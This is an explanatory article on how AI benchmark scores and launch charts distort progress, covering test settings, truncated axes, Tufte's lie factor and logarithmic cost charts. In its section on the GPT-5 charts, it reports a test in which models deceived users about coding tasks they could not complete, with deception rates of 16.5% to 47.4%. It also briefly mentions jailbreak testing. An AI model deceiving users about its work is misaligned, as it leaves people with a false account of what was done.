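# Graphical and statistical distortions in reports of AI progress

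## What a benchmark score is and how it reaches a chart

AI companies and researchers report AI progress mostly through benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. A company that releases a model usually publishes a table or a few charts comparing its scores with those of older and competing models. Even when every number on such a chart is correct, it can make the model look better or worse than it is, or mislead readers about how fast AI is improving.

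Much of the distortion starts before anyone draws the chart. A tester makes many small choices in turning a set of tasks into a single percentage, and most of them can change the percentage even if the model stays the same.

### One score from task to table

RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* describes the early procedure for testing a language model as "prompt in, completion out, grade it". Current models work as agents that operate software over many steps, so the tester has to supply the software too. A score that Anthropic published for its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 is a useful example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical report released with the model, sets out most of the steps that produced the score.

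The benchmark is OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks. In each, the model operates a computer by receiving screenshots and responding with mouse and keyboard actions. The evaluator must choose which tasks to count, since benchmark makers repair faulty tasks and issue new versions. Anthropic used the August 2026 version with later fixes, some of which it had proposed. On ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs scored below 90% on the tests. The exclusion is sensible, but Anthropic's 87.6% is not comparable with a score on all 200 tasks.

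A score also depends on the model's settings. Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. Anthropic ran OSWorld at "max", the highest setting. But according to its launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model starts at "high" in Anthropic's coding tool and at "medium" on its website, so the headline scores describe a setting that many users never choose. On CursorBench, a set of coding tasks from the software company Cursor, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at max and 68.0% at medium. More effort can also lower the score. On FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, the score peaked at medium because at higher settings the model made small, unrequested edits, which count as failures under the benchmark's rules.

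More effort takes more inference compute, the computing needed to run a trained model on a task. Testers measure it in money, time or tokens, the chunks of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a test of the model's successor, the average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54.

Safeguards can also affect a model's score. Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable 5.1 with strict safeguards and Mythos 5.1 with looser ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Each score has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1.6 to 2 points, so chance may account for part of the gap. On OSWorld, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero wherever a safeguard intervened, which probably makes its score too low. Outside testers had more trouble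 in June with the earlier Fable 5, which refused some of their prompts or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Several organisations told *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5.

During a test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools, sets its limits and collects its answers. For OSWorld, the harness allowed 500 actions per task. Tools can matter more than a change of model. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% when it could only look at the image and 86.2% when it could also crop the image and run code. The research group Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also reports that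 some firms that host open models set the token budget, the most text a model may read and write on one task, so low that answers broke off and the model lost marks.

The hardware used to run a benchmark also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, varying only the memory and processing power. The most generous setup scored 6 percentage points higher than the strictest. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, and the rest came from solutions that work only on a bigger machine, such as installing a large software library when a leaner program would have worked.

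A score also depends on how many attempts a model gets at each task. Anthropic ran the OSWorld tasks five times and averaged the results. This average is a pass@1 score, the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt. If Anthropic had counted a task as solved when any of the five attempts succeeded, the same runs would almost certainly have produced a higher score. A 2025 dispute over xAI's charts for Grok 3 was about a choice of this kind.

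Scripts can then grade the work on many tasks, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge for the rest. The paper on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, found that changing the judge model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the order of the systems stays the same. Scripts make mistakes too. When Anthropic reviewed failures on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, it found valid programs that had failed because the hidden tests fitted one particular solution.

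The last step is to add up the checkpoints in each OSWorld task, which can be done in two ways. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, so a model that passes nine of ten equally weighted checkpoints earns 0.9 for that task. The strict score gives that model 0 because it requires all ten. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% by the partial rule and 41.7% by the strict one, which means it fully completed about 45 of the 108 tasks. Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5 rank in the same order under both rules, but the choice of rule matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model can do a job unsupervised.

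Anthropic put both figures in the table in its launch post, beside the scores of its two earlier models. Readers compare the new scores with these earlier ones, which are called baselines. A baseline can also be a human's score or a rival model's, but Anthropic showed no rival on OSWorld because published results came from earlier versions of the tasks.

### Three groups of distortion

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, written by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan in July 2024, gives four reasons why the headline numbers in such tables mislead. Companies pick the benchmarks and test methods that suit them. Models change while keeping their names, so comparisons become outdated. An average hides what a model is good and bad at. And benchmarks mostly measure something other than what users want. Most of Chan's examples, now dated, came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the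 top scores were already close together. Chan thought the difference between 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus and 86.4% for GPT-4 probably meant very little. This is called saturation, which occurs when the top scores on a benchmark are too near the maximum to separate models. The same has happened on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, where the four models in Anthropic's September summary all scored between 96.5% and 98.5%.

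Chan's last reason concerns the benchmarks themselves more than the reports about them. It is a serious worry. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half relied on a contested definition of the ability being tested or on no definition at all. But a chart can mislead even when the benchmark is good, and the ways it does so fall into three groups.

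Some distortions come from how a chart is drawn. A truncated axis, which does not start at zero, makes a small difference between bars look large. In charts shown at OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the heights of some bars did not match the numbers printed on them. A careful reader can often correct for these distortions using the chart alone, by reading the numbers instead of comparing the bars' heights.

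Other distortions come from how the scores were measured, and readers need the small print to detect them. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, its chart gave the model 88.7% on MMLU. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step but had not done so for the other models in the chart. Chan pointed out that GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the others. The caption mentioned GPT-4o's step-by-step prompting but not that the other models were tested without it.

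Distortions of selection are the hardest to see, because the omitted results are not on the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o post covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 a few months before, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. Fable 5.1 leads on all seven benchmarks in Anthropic's launch table. The summary table in the system card has thirteen benchmarks, and Fable 5.1 trails at least one other model on five of them, none of which appears in the launch post. Most of the deficits are small, the largest is 4.7 points, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for leaving those benchmarks out (one of the five is ARC-AGI-1, which is saturated). Still, someone who read only the launch post would conclude that the model led on every benchmark.

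### False numbers, misleading numbers and mistakes

None of the scores in those examples was false. Chan thought that outright fraud was rare and that specific claims about benchmark results were "almost always correct", and some later evidence supports this. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, on eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared its results with the scores the developers published or endorsed. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and chance could explain all eight gaps. But the check covered only one benchmark, and with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, it would have detected only gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points or more.

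A large gap between two reported scores for the same model does not necessarily mean that either is false. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got 55%, averaged over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings and added that the exact cause is hard to find because testers often do not publish their settings.

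Meta's Llama 4, from 2025, is the clearest recent case of something worse. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft treat this as admitted manipulation. If LeCun's account is right, each score may have been real, but no single model achieved all the scores reported under the Llama 4 name.

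Companies also make plain mistakes when they rush to finish documents of several hundred pages. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists two corrections made two days after the model's release in June 2026. Anthropic fixed figures in three sections that were labeled Mythos instead of Fable, and changed the reported effort setting at which the model did best on one benchmark from max to high. Outsiders can have trouble telling an error from a trick on the day of release, and a prompt correction is one of the few things that help them do so.

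### Who publishes scores and who relies on them

Developers publish the most widely circulated scores, and they have the most to gain from them. Branford and Kraft list praise, downloads, citations and trust as the benefits of a winning score. Independent testers such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run many of the same benchmarks, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that the testers' scores are not the most cited.

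Testers have interests of their own, since they need readers and depend on developers for early access to models. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before its release but still reported that the model cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, while Anthropic was advertising a saving of about 25% on typical workloads. Both figures can be right, since Anthropic worked from customers' usage at the default effort and Artificial Analysis ran its own tests at max effort. A worse case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned and OpenAI paid for. The two did not disclose the arrangement until OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly by citing the model's FrontierMath score.

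Academics build many of the benchmarks, and they gain citations and standing when others adopt them. Government institutes sell no models and want results they can base oversight on. As part of a wider effort to set reporting standards, ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, advises every kind of evaluator to disclose any relationship with the developer.

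People who use the charts seldom see how the scores were produced. Buyers use the charts to choose models. Journalists work fast, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) called the results "potentially industry-changing" less than an hour after the announcement. Forecasters fit trend lines to the scores, so they can mistake a change in test method for a change in the pace of AI progress.

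For people who decide whether a model is safe to release, a score that is too low may be more dangerous than one that is too high. OpenAI once tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. Experts with access to the model did better at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate questions, which required a stricter statistical threshold, and reported no significant effect. Chan objected that the stages were parts of one task and that the improvement was significant when they were taken together. Saturation can also make a score hard to interpret. In September 2026, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds for manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as its targets.

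## Checking the bars and the vertical axis

The quickest way to check a bar chart is to measure the bars with a ruler and compare their heights with the printed numbers. If one model scored twice as high as another, its bar should be twice as tall. If it isn't, either the chart contains a mistake or the vertical axis doesn't start at zero.

### Bars that do not match their numbers

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025. A chart shown early in the livestream gave SWE-bench Verified coding scores of 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for the company's earlier reasoning model o3, and 30.8% for GPT-4o. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height. The bar for GPT-5's score without extended reasoning, 52.8%, was also taller than the bar for o3's 69.1%. Anyone who only glanced at the bars would have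 thought GPT-5 was far ahead of o3, when the gap was 5.8 points.

A later chart showed how often the models deceived their users. In one test, OpenAI gave them coding tasks they could not complete, for instance because they had no network access. The printed deception rates were 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* noted that another pair of bars on the same slide, for 9% and 86.7%, had the right proportions. OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%. Since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, the bars had been right and the printed 50.0% was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated the day of the launch, gives the rates as 0.17 and 0.47.

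Reading the numbers and ignoring the bars would have misled people about the deception test, although it is usually good advice. If a bar and its number don't match, at least one is wrong, and readers can find out which by looking for the same figure in a second document.

OpenAI apologised for an "unintentional chart crime" and corrected its launch post. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*, chief executive Sam Altman said that one slide had accurate numbers and wrong bars, that another had wrong numbers, and that staff had been working late and were very tired. The deception slide makes this explanation easier to believe, because a company trying to flatter its model would be unlikely to triple the model's reported deception rate. (Tech.co mistakenly wrote that the charts made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was.) The coding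 chart did flatter GPT-5. PC Gamer found the uncorrected video still on OpenAI's YouTube channel after the post had been corrected.

When OpenAI corrected the coding chart, it added a note that the scores came from 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some observers suspected that it had dropped 23 unfavourable ones to beat the 74.5% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 solved. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would have been 71.5%, and if it had solved them all, 76.1%. The omission could therefore have decided which model came first, but otherwise it could not have changed the results much.

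### Where the axis starts

No choice of axis could have made the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% the same height. Truncating an axis is harder to spot than a drawing error because it cuts the same amount off every bar, which changes their proportions but not their order.

According to Blockchain News' *Latest Analysis* (2026), Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, objected in February 2026 to an AI performance graphic whose axis did not start at zero, so that a difference of 1% looked large. For example, if one score is 80% and another is 80.8%, the second is 1% higher, but on an axis that starts at 79% its bar is 80% taller.

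Dean recommended *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, a 1983 book by the statistician Edward Tufte. Tufte's principle of graphical integrity, as *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019) explains it, is that visual proportions should match the proportions in the data. Tufte also proposed a measure of how far a chart departs from this, the lie factor:

lie factor = relative change shown in the graphic ÷ relative change in the data

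A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. The two scores in OpenAI's chart, 69.1% and 74.9%, differ by 5.8 points, which is a relative gain of 8.4% (5.8 ÷ 69.1). If the axis starts at 65%, the bars are 4.1 and 9.9 units tall, so the second bar is 141% taller than the first. Dividing 141 by 8.4 gives a lie factor of about 17.

For truncated bars, the formula simplifies to the lower score divided by its distance from the start of the axis, here 69.1 ÷ 4.1. The new model's score cancels out, so the exaggeration depends only on the older model's score and where the axis starts. Starting the axis at 40% gives a lie factor of 2.4, at 60% it is 7.6, and at 68% it is 63.

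If a bar chart has no numbers on its vertical axis, a reader can still work out where the axis starts from any two labelled bars of different heights. The reader multiplies the taller bar's height by the shorter bar's score, subtracts the shorter bar's height times the taller bar's score, and divides the result by the difference in height. If bars labelled 69.1% and 74.9% measure 41 and 99 millimetres, the axis starts at (99 × 69.1 − 41 × 74.9) ÷ 58 = 65%. On a chart with three or more bars, every such pair should give the same answer. If they don't, at least one bar or label is wrong.

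In July 2026, people also complained about the axis ranges in Anthropic's chart for Claude Opus 5. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thought the chart showed that Anthropic trusted Claude too much, rather than that it was hyping the model. If he was right, the chart was more like OpenAI's late-night mistakes than a sales trick, but readers have to correct for the axis ranges either way.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI 3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. Bars show that ratio correctly only if the axis starts at zero. The announcement also reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench 3.2 at half the cost. On an axis from 0 to 100%, the two scores would almost coincide, as they should. On an axis from 70% to 75%, a gap of half a percentage point would take up a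 tenth of the chart's height and make Opus 5 look further behind than it was.

### How much truncation affects readers

*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reports three online experiments on this effect. In the first, 40 people each saw 48 simple charts in which values rose or fell by 12.5% or 25%. The axis started at 0, 25% or 50%, and participants rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting it at 50% raised it further. Line charts exaggerated the change about as much as bar charts.

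The second experiment tested a common remedy, marking the truncation openly. Some of the 32 participants' charts had a visible break in the axis and the bars, and others had bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither design reduced the ratings significantly, although the result was borderline. In the third experiment, 25 people typed the values of the first and last bars before giving a rating. The numbers they typed did not overstate the change when the axis was truncated, but they still rated the change as more severe when the axis started higher.

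Warnings do not seem to solve the problem either. In the five studies in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019), 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted even after the researchers taught people about truncation. People who did better on a test of graph reading were no less affected. PhD students were susceptible too, though those in quantitative fields were slightly less so when they had no warning.

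Other researchers found much weaker effects. Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, randomly assigned people to see a normal or a truncated line chart in one of two contexts. Truncation did not significantly affect their opinion of the trend or their estimate of its size, and only the context changed their opinions. Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*, compared 14 kinds of misleading chart by asking 68 students questions with right and wrong answers. The odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times higher with a normal bar chart than with a truncated one, a difference the researchers classed as negligible. The odds were 15 times higher with a normal line chart than with one that had uneven time intervals.

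The studies probably disagree largely because the researchers asked different questions. Truncation changes how big a difference feels more than it changes the figures people read off a chart. The Driessen result is harder to explain this way because it also covers opinions. It suggests that people who already have views on a subject rely less on the shape of the line. A truncated axis may therefore do little to mislead a buyer who compares two models by their printed scores, but it is more likely to mislead someone who scrolls past the chart and remembers only that one model was "way ahead".

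*To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) tested 122 participants on bar charts with truncated axes. Truncation made almost no difference when participants compared the gaps between bars. But the chance of a correct answer fell by about 12.5 percentage points when they compared percentage changes and truncation had reversed which change looked larger.

When an AI chart shows several benchmarks side by side, starting the vertical axis above zero can make the smaller relative gain look like the larger one. Suppose an upgrade raises a model's score from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 50% to 60% on another. The relative gains are 25% and 20%. If the axis starts at 40%, the bar for the first benchmark grows from 20 to 35 units, a rise of 75%, and the bar for the second grows from 10 to 20, a rise of 100%.

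### When a narrow axis is reasonable

EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025), written after the GPT-5 launch, lists truncated axes and missing error bars among the common mistakes in AI charts. Most experts on graphics would agree that truncating the axis of a bar chart is a mistake. They usually argue that a bar represents a number by its length, so cutting off the bottom means the lengths are no longer proportional to the numbers.

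Line charts and dot charts represent numbers by position, and many of the same experts say their axes can start anywhere. Correll and colleagues quote Tufte's advice that a chart of values over time should use "a baseline that shows the *data*, not the zero point". They also reproduce a global temperature chart, tweeted by *National Review*, whose untruncated axis starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit and makes global warming almost invisible. *Introducing hat graphs* proposes replacing bars with a shape that has no misleading length, so that the designer can choose an axis range that makes small effects look small and big ones look big.

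The experiment with line charts weakens the argument from position, because people rated differences as equally severe in truncated line charts and truncated bar charts. Correll and colleagues still did not conclude that every axis should start at zero. They argued that no chart can show how important a difference is unless someone first decides what size of difference matters. For an AI benchmark, a designer might reasonably choose a range wide enough that a difference small enough to be due to chance looks trivial.

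Saturated benchmarks are the strongest reason not to start an accuracy axis at zero. When a model improves from 98% to 99%, its bar on a full axis grows by about 1%, which few people would notice, but the model makes half as many errors. Starting the axis at 97% would make the second bar twice as tall as the first, and Tufte's formula would give a lie factor of 98. If the error rate is what matters, though, the full axis hides a large improvement.

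A designer can avoid the dilemma by plotting the error rate on an axis that starts at zero. The bars are then 2 and 1 units tall, and the lie factor is 1.

### Accuracy, error rate and log-odds

The same scores can look like rapid progress or hardly any, depending on the scale. Besides accuracy and error rate, a chart can plot log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one. A model with 98% accuracy gives 49 right answers for each wrong one, so its log-odds are 3.89. At 99% accuracy it gives 99, so its log-odds are 4.60.

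| Change in score | Points gained | Relative gain in accuracy | Relative fall in error rate | Rise in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 100% | 1% | 0.70 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.04 |
| 69.1% to 74.9% | 5.8 | 8.4% | 18.8% | 0.29 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1% | 50% | 0.70 |

A gain in accuracy, measured in percentage points, is the number of additional tasks the model will complete out of a hundred. That is usually what matters to a user when failures do little harm and are easy to notice. A relative gain should be reported with the underlying scores, since a tripled score could mean a rise from 3% to 9% or from 30% to 90%.

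The error rate matters more when each failure has serious consequences, or when a model has to get many steps right in a row. If a job has 50 steps, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, a model with 98% accuracy per step completes the job about 36% of the time, and a model with 99% accuracy completes it about 60% of the time. A developer who reported only that accuracy rose by one point would understate the improvement.

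Log-odds are useful for comparing progress at different levels of difficulty. Gains in accuracy must shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the model keeps improving at the same pace, but log-odds have no ceiling. In the simplest statistical models of testing, a test-taker's log-odds of answering a question correctly equal their ability minus the question's difficulty, so equal gains in ability produce equal steps on this scale. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the correspondence is rough. Log-odds are also undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%, and few readers have an intuitive sense of what a rise of 0.7 means.

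Both the error rate and the log-odds become unreliable as scores approach 100%. If 1% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model would score about 99%. A model that rises from 98% to 99% might have eliminated its last real errors, but a rise beyond 99% might mean only that it had learned to reproduce the mistakes in the key.

The choice of scale can matter a lot when reporting safety results, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reported the share of responses that were not unsafe and described the reasoning version of GPT-5 as generally "on par" with o3. On prompts about violence, GPT-5 scored 0.999 and o3 scored 0.992, which means about 1 unsafe response per thousand for GPT-5 and 8 for o3. GPT-5 also had the lower error rate in the other three categories. Because the scores are rounded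 to three decimal places, o3's error rate on violence could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 times GPT-5's, and if the test used few prompts, some of the difference could be due to chance. Still, for readers concerned with how often jailbreaks succeed, "on par" may have understated GPT-5's improvement.

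## Reading a chart whose cost axis is logarithmic

The horizontal axis can mislead as much as the vertical one. Since late 2024, AI companies and testers have often plotted benchmark scores against cost on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost, usually by ten. If a model's scores form a straight line on such a chart, every equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor, even though the model appears to improve steadily.

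### Two axes with opposite effects

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Readers usually see this scale on the vertical axis. For example, a chart of Moore's law plots the number of transistors on a chip, from 1,000 to 50 billion, against the year. The points fall close to a straight line because the number grows by about the same factor every year. On an ordinary axis, the curve would stay near the bottom for decades and then rise steeply, so the logarithmic axis makes exponential growth look modest.

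A logarithmic cost axis does the opposite, making gains that require exponentially rising costs look steady. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, explained the difference in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), after seeing many people get excited about results they had misread. The technical names for the two kinds of chart, log-linear and linear-log, are easy to mix up, so Ord proposed calling any chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis a log-x chart.

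A straight line on a log-x chart has this formula:

score = a + b × log10(cost)

Here a is the score at a cost of one unit, and b is how many points the model gains each time the cost rises tenfold. Gaining d points means multiplying the cost by 10^(d/b). Suppose b is 15 and a model scores 40% at $1 per task.

| Score | Cost per task | Extra cost of the last 15 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $1 | |
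| 55% | $10 | $9 |
| 70% | $100 | $90 |
| 85% | $1,000 | $900 |

Scoring 70% costs 100 times as much as scoring 40%. Each additional point raises the cost by about 17%, since 10^(1/15) is about 1.17, and these increases compound. If a score of 40% costs $1, going from 40% to 41% adds 17 cents, while going from 69% to 70% adds about $14.

A reader can calculate b from any two points on a chart by dividing the difference in score by the number of tenfold steps between the costs. The formula only holds for the middle of the range, though, because scores can't go above 100%. Over a wide enough range of costs, the line bends into an S-curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Ord found that such curves usually look straight between about 20% and 80%, where most of the gains occur.

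### The o1 chart and brute force

OpenAI started the fashion for such charts in September 2024, when it announced its first reasoning model, o1. The chart in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has two panels, each showing o1's pass@1 score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The horizontal axis shows the computing used for training in one panel and for answering the questions in the other. OpenAI wrote that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of computing. It labelled both horizontal axes as logarithmic but printed no amounts on them.

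OpenAI later published a version with relative amounts, which Ord used in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* to work out the slopes. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, so b is about 30 and each point takes 8% more compute than the last. The training panel looks similar, but its slope is half as steep. Using 100 times as much training compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, and Ord estimated that the full climb from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

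A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over everyone who uses the model, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model answers a question. Readers therefore need to know which cost is on the axis, and sometimes they have to guess. When OpenAI launched o3, the successor to o1, it showed a similar chart in a livestream without explaining what kind of compute the axis measured. Epoch AI concluded that it was most likely the compute used for reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training compute would probably have done worse.

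Ord then compared the o1 chart with brute force, which here means running a model repeatedly and keeping the best answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) had reported results from this method, which also looked straight on a log-x chart through the middle of the range. Exponentially rising costs are typical of brute force, but some refined methods have them too, so a straight line can't show which kind of method a model is using. Ord guessed that o1 was better than brute force, partly because it had taken OpenAI so long to develop, but he thought the published data provided little evidence of this.

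### The o3 result on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, presented results for a preview version of o3. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. The released versions of o1 had scored between 25% and 32%. ARC Prize plotted the scores on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, and most people took the chart to mean that o3 was far better than o1.

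Ord objected that nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. The o3 points were higher than the o1 points, but also much further to the right. He estimated that the low-compute version of o3 used more than 10 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and that the high-compute version used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI was spending about $3,000 on a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. ARC Prize, which had paid people to solve the puzzles, put the human cost at about $5. The preview of o3 had also trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which Ord thought presumably raised its scores by an unknown amount.

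Ord still thought that o3 probably did better than o1 for a given cost, because the points for the two models seemed to lie on different lines. He considered the chart weak evidence for this, but was more confident that it gave a false impression of the speed of progress. The two sets of results came out only months apart, but he thought it would take years for a score like o3's to become affordable.

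### Checking the cost of o3

The $3,000 figure was uncertain from the start because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. The original version of ARC Prize's page, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024), gave no cost for the high-compute runs, only a note that they took roughly 172 times as much computing as the low-compute ones. The low-compute runs cost about $20 per puzzle, and 172 times $20 is $3,440.

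In March 2025, ARC Prize raised its estimates of o3's running cost tenfold because it had decided that o3 probably cost about as much to run as o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported the change. ARC Prize has since revised them again, and its page now uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

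| Estimate | Price used | Low-compute run, per puzzle | High-compute run, per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Early estimate | $20 | About $3,400 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $200 | About $30,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

The current figures are only about a third higher than the original ones, though people still quote the tenfold increase. One row of the page's table still uses the old price. It gives the cost of the low-compute run on 400 public puzzles as $66,772, or $167 per puzzle. That run used 111 million tokens, which at $80 per million would cost $8,880, or about $22 per puzzle. ARC Prize seems to have updated the other three rows and missed this one.

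The revisions to o3's estimated cost moved it sideways on the chart and changed how its result was judged. After the March increase, Ord (2025) wrote that o3 was "barely above the o1 trend" and that its training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the rest. Ord later found that several of OpenAI's reasoning models gain about 30 points on ARC-AGI-1 for every tenfold increase in cost. As a rough calculation, if o1 scored 25% and o3 cost ten times as much, o1's trend would reach about 55% at o3's cost, well below o3's 75.7%. If o3 cost a hundred times as much, the trend would reach about 85%, above o3's score. At today's estimate, Ord's original, more favourable reading looks right again.

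None of this changes the ratio between o3's own two runs, which comes from token counts. ARC Prize reports 33.5 million tokens for the low-compute run and 5.7 billion for the high-compute one. Dividing by 100 puzzles and by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases, so the extra money paid for more attempts, not longer ones. Ord calculated that o3 wrote about as much text per puzzle in the high-compute run as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains.

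Those extra attempts raised the score by 11.8 points for 172 times the computing, so b, the gain per tenfold increase in computing, was only about 5 points, and each point took roughly 55% more computing than the last. This was partly because the score was already close to the ceiling. The same gain looks better as a fall in the error rate, which nearly halved, from 24.3% to 12.5%. But the returns were poor even allowing for the ceiling, since the log-odds rose by only 0.8, compared with 2.8 for a climb from 20% to 80%, which typically takes 100 times the computing.

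ARC Prize denied that o3's scores were "just the result of applying brute force compute". It noted that GPT-4o had scored 5% and argued that no amount of extra computing would have got results like o3's from GPT-4. That seems right, and it is compatible with Ord's argument. Repeated attempts account for the gap between o3's two scores, but they don't explain how o3 reached 75.7% with six attempts. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model is the harder comparison, and the chart had no points where it and o3 cost the same.

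### What real progress would look like

A log-x chart can show three ways in which a new model improves on an old one. The new model's curve can be further to the left, which means the model reaches the same score for less money. The curve can also be steeper or level off at a higher score.

Ord was least impressed by a move to the left, because dividing an exponential cost by a constant only delays the problem. A steeper slope helps more as the target score rises. If b doubles from 15 to 30 points per tenfold increase in cost, a gain of 30 points requires 10 times the cost instead of 100. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets chess programs skip lines of play that can't affect their choice of move. It halves the exponent in the cost of searching ahead, which would double the slope on a log-x chart. A higher plateau can matter even more. If the old model levels off at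 40% and the new one at 80%, no budget would get the old model to 60%.

To tell these apart, readers need each model's scores at several costs, over ranges that overlap. Ord also wanted developers to add a curve for brute force and one for people. His example was a chart by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which plots performance on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. The human curve is steeper than the models' curves, which a single human score would not show.

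Within months, OpenAI published better charts. These 2025 charts compared o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5, at a range of token counts. Ord found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same AIME score, and that GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark. If a line rises 30 points for each tenfold increase in cost, cutting the cost to a third is equivalent to gaining 14 points at a fixed cost (30 × log10(3) = 14.3). A developer can report whichever figure sounds better, and a reader who knows the slope can convert it into the other.

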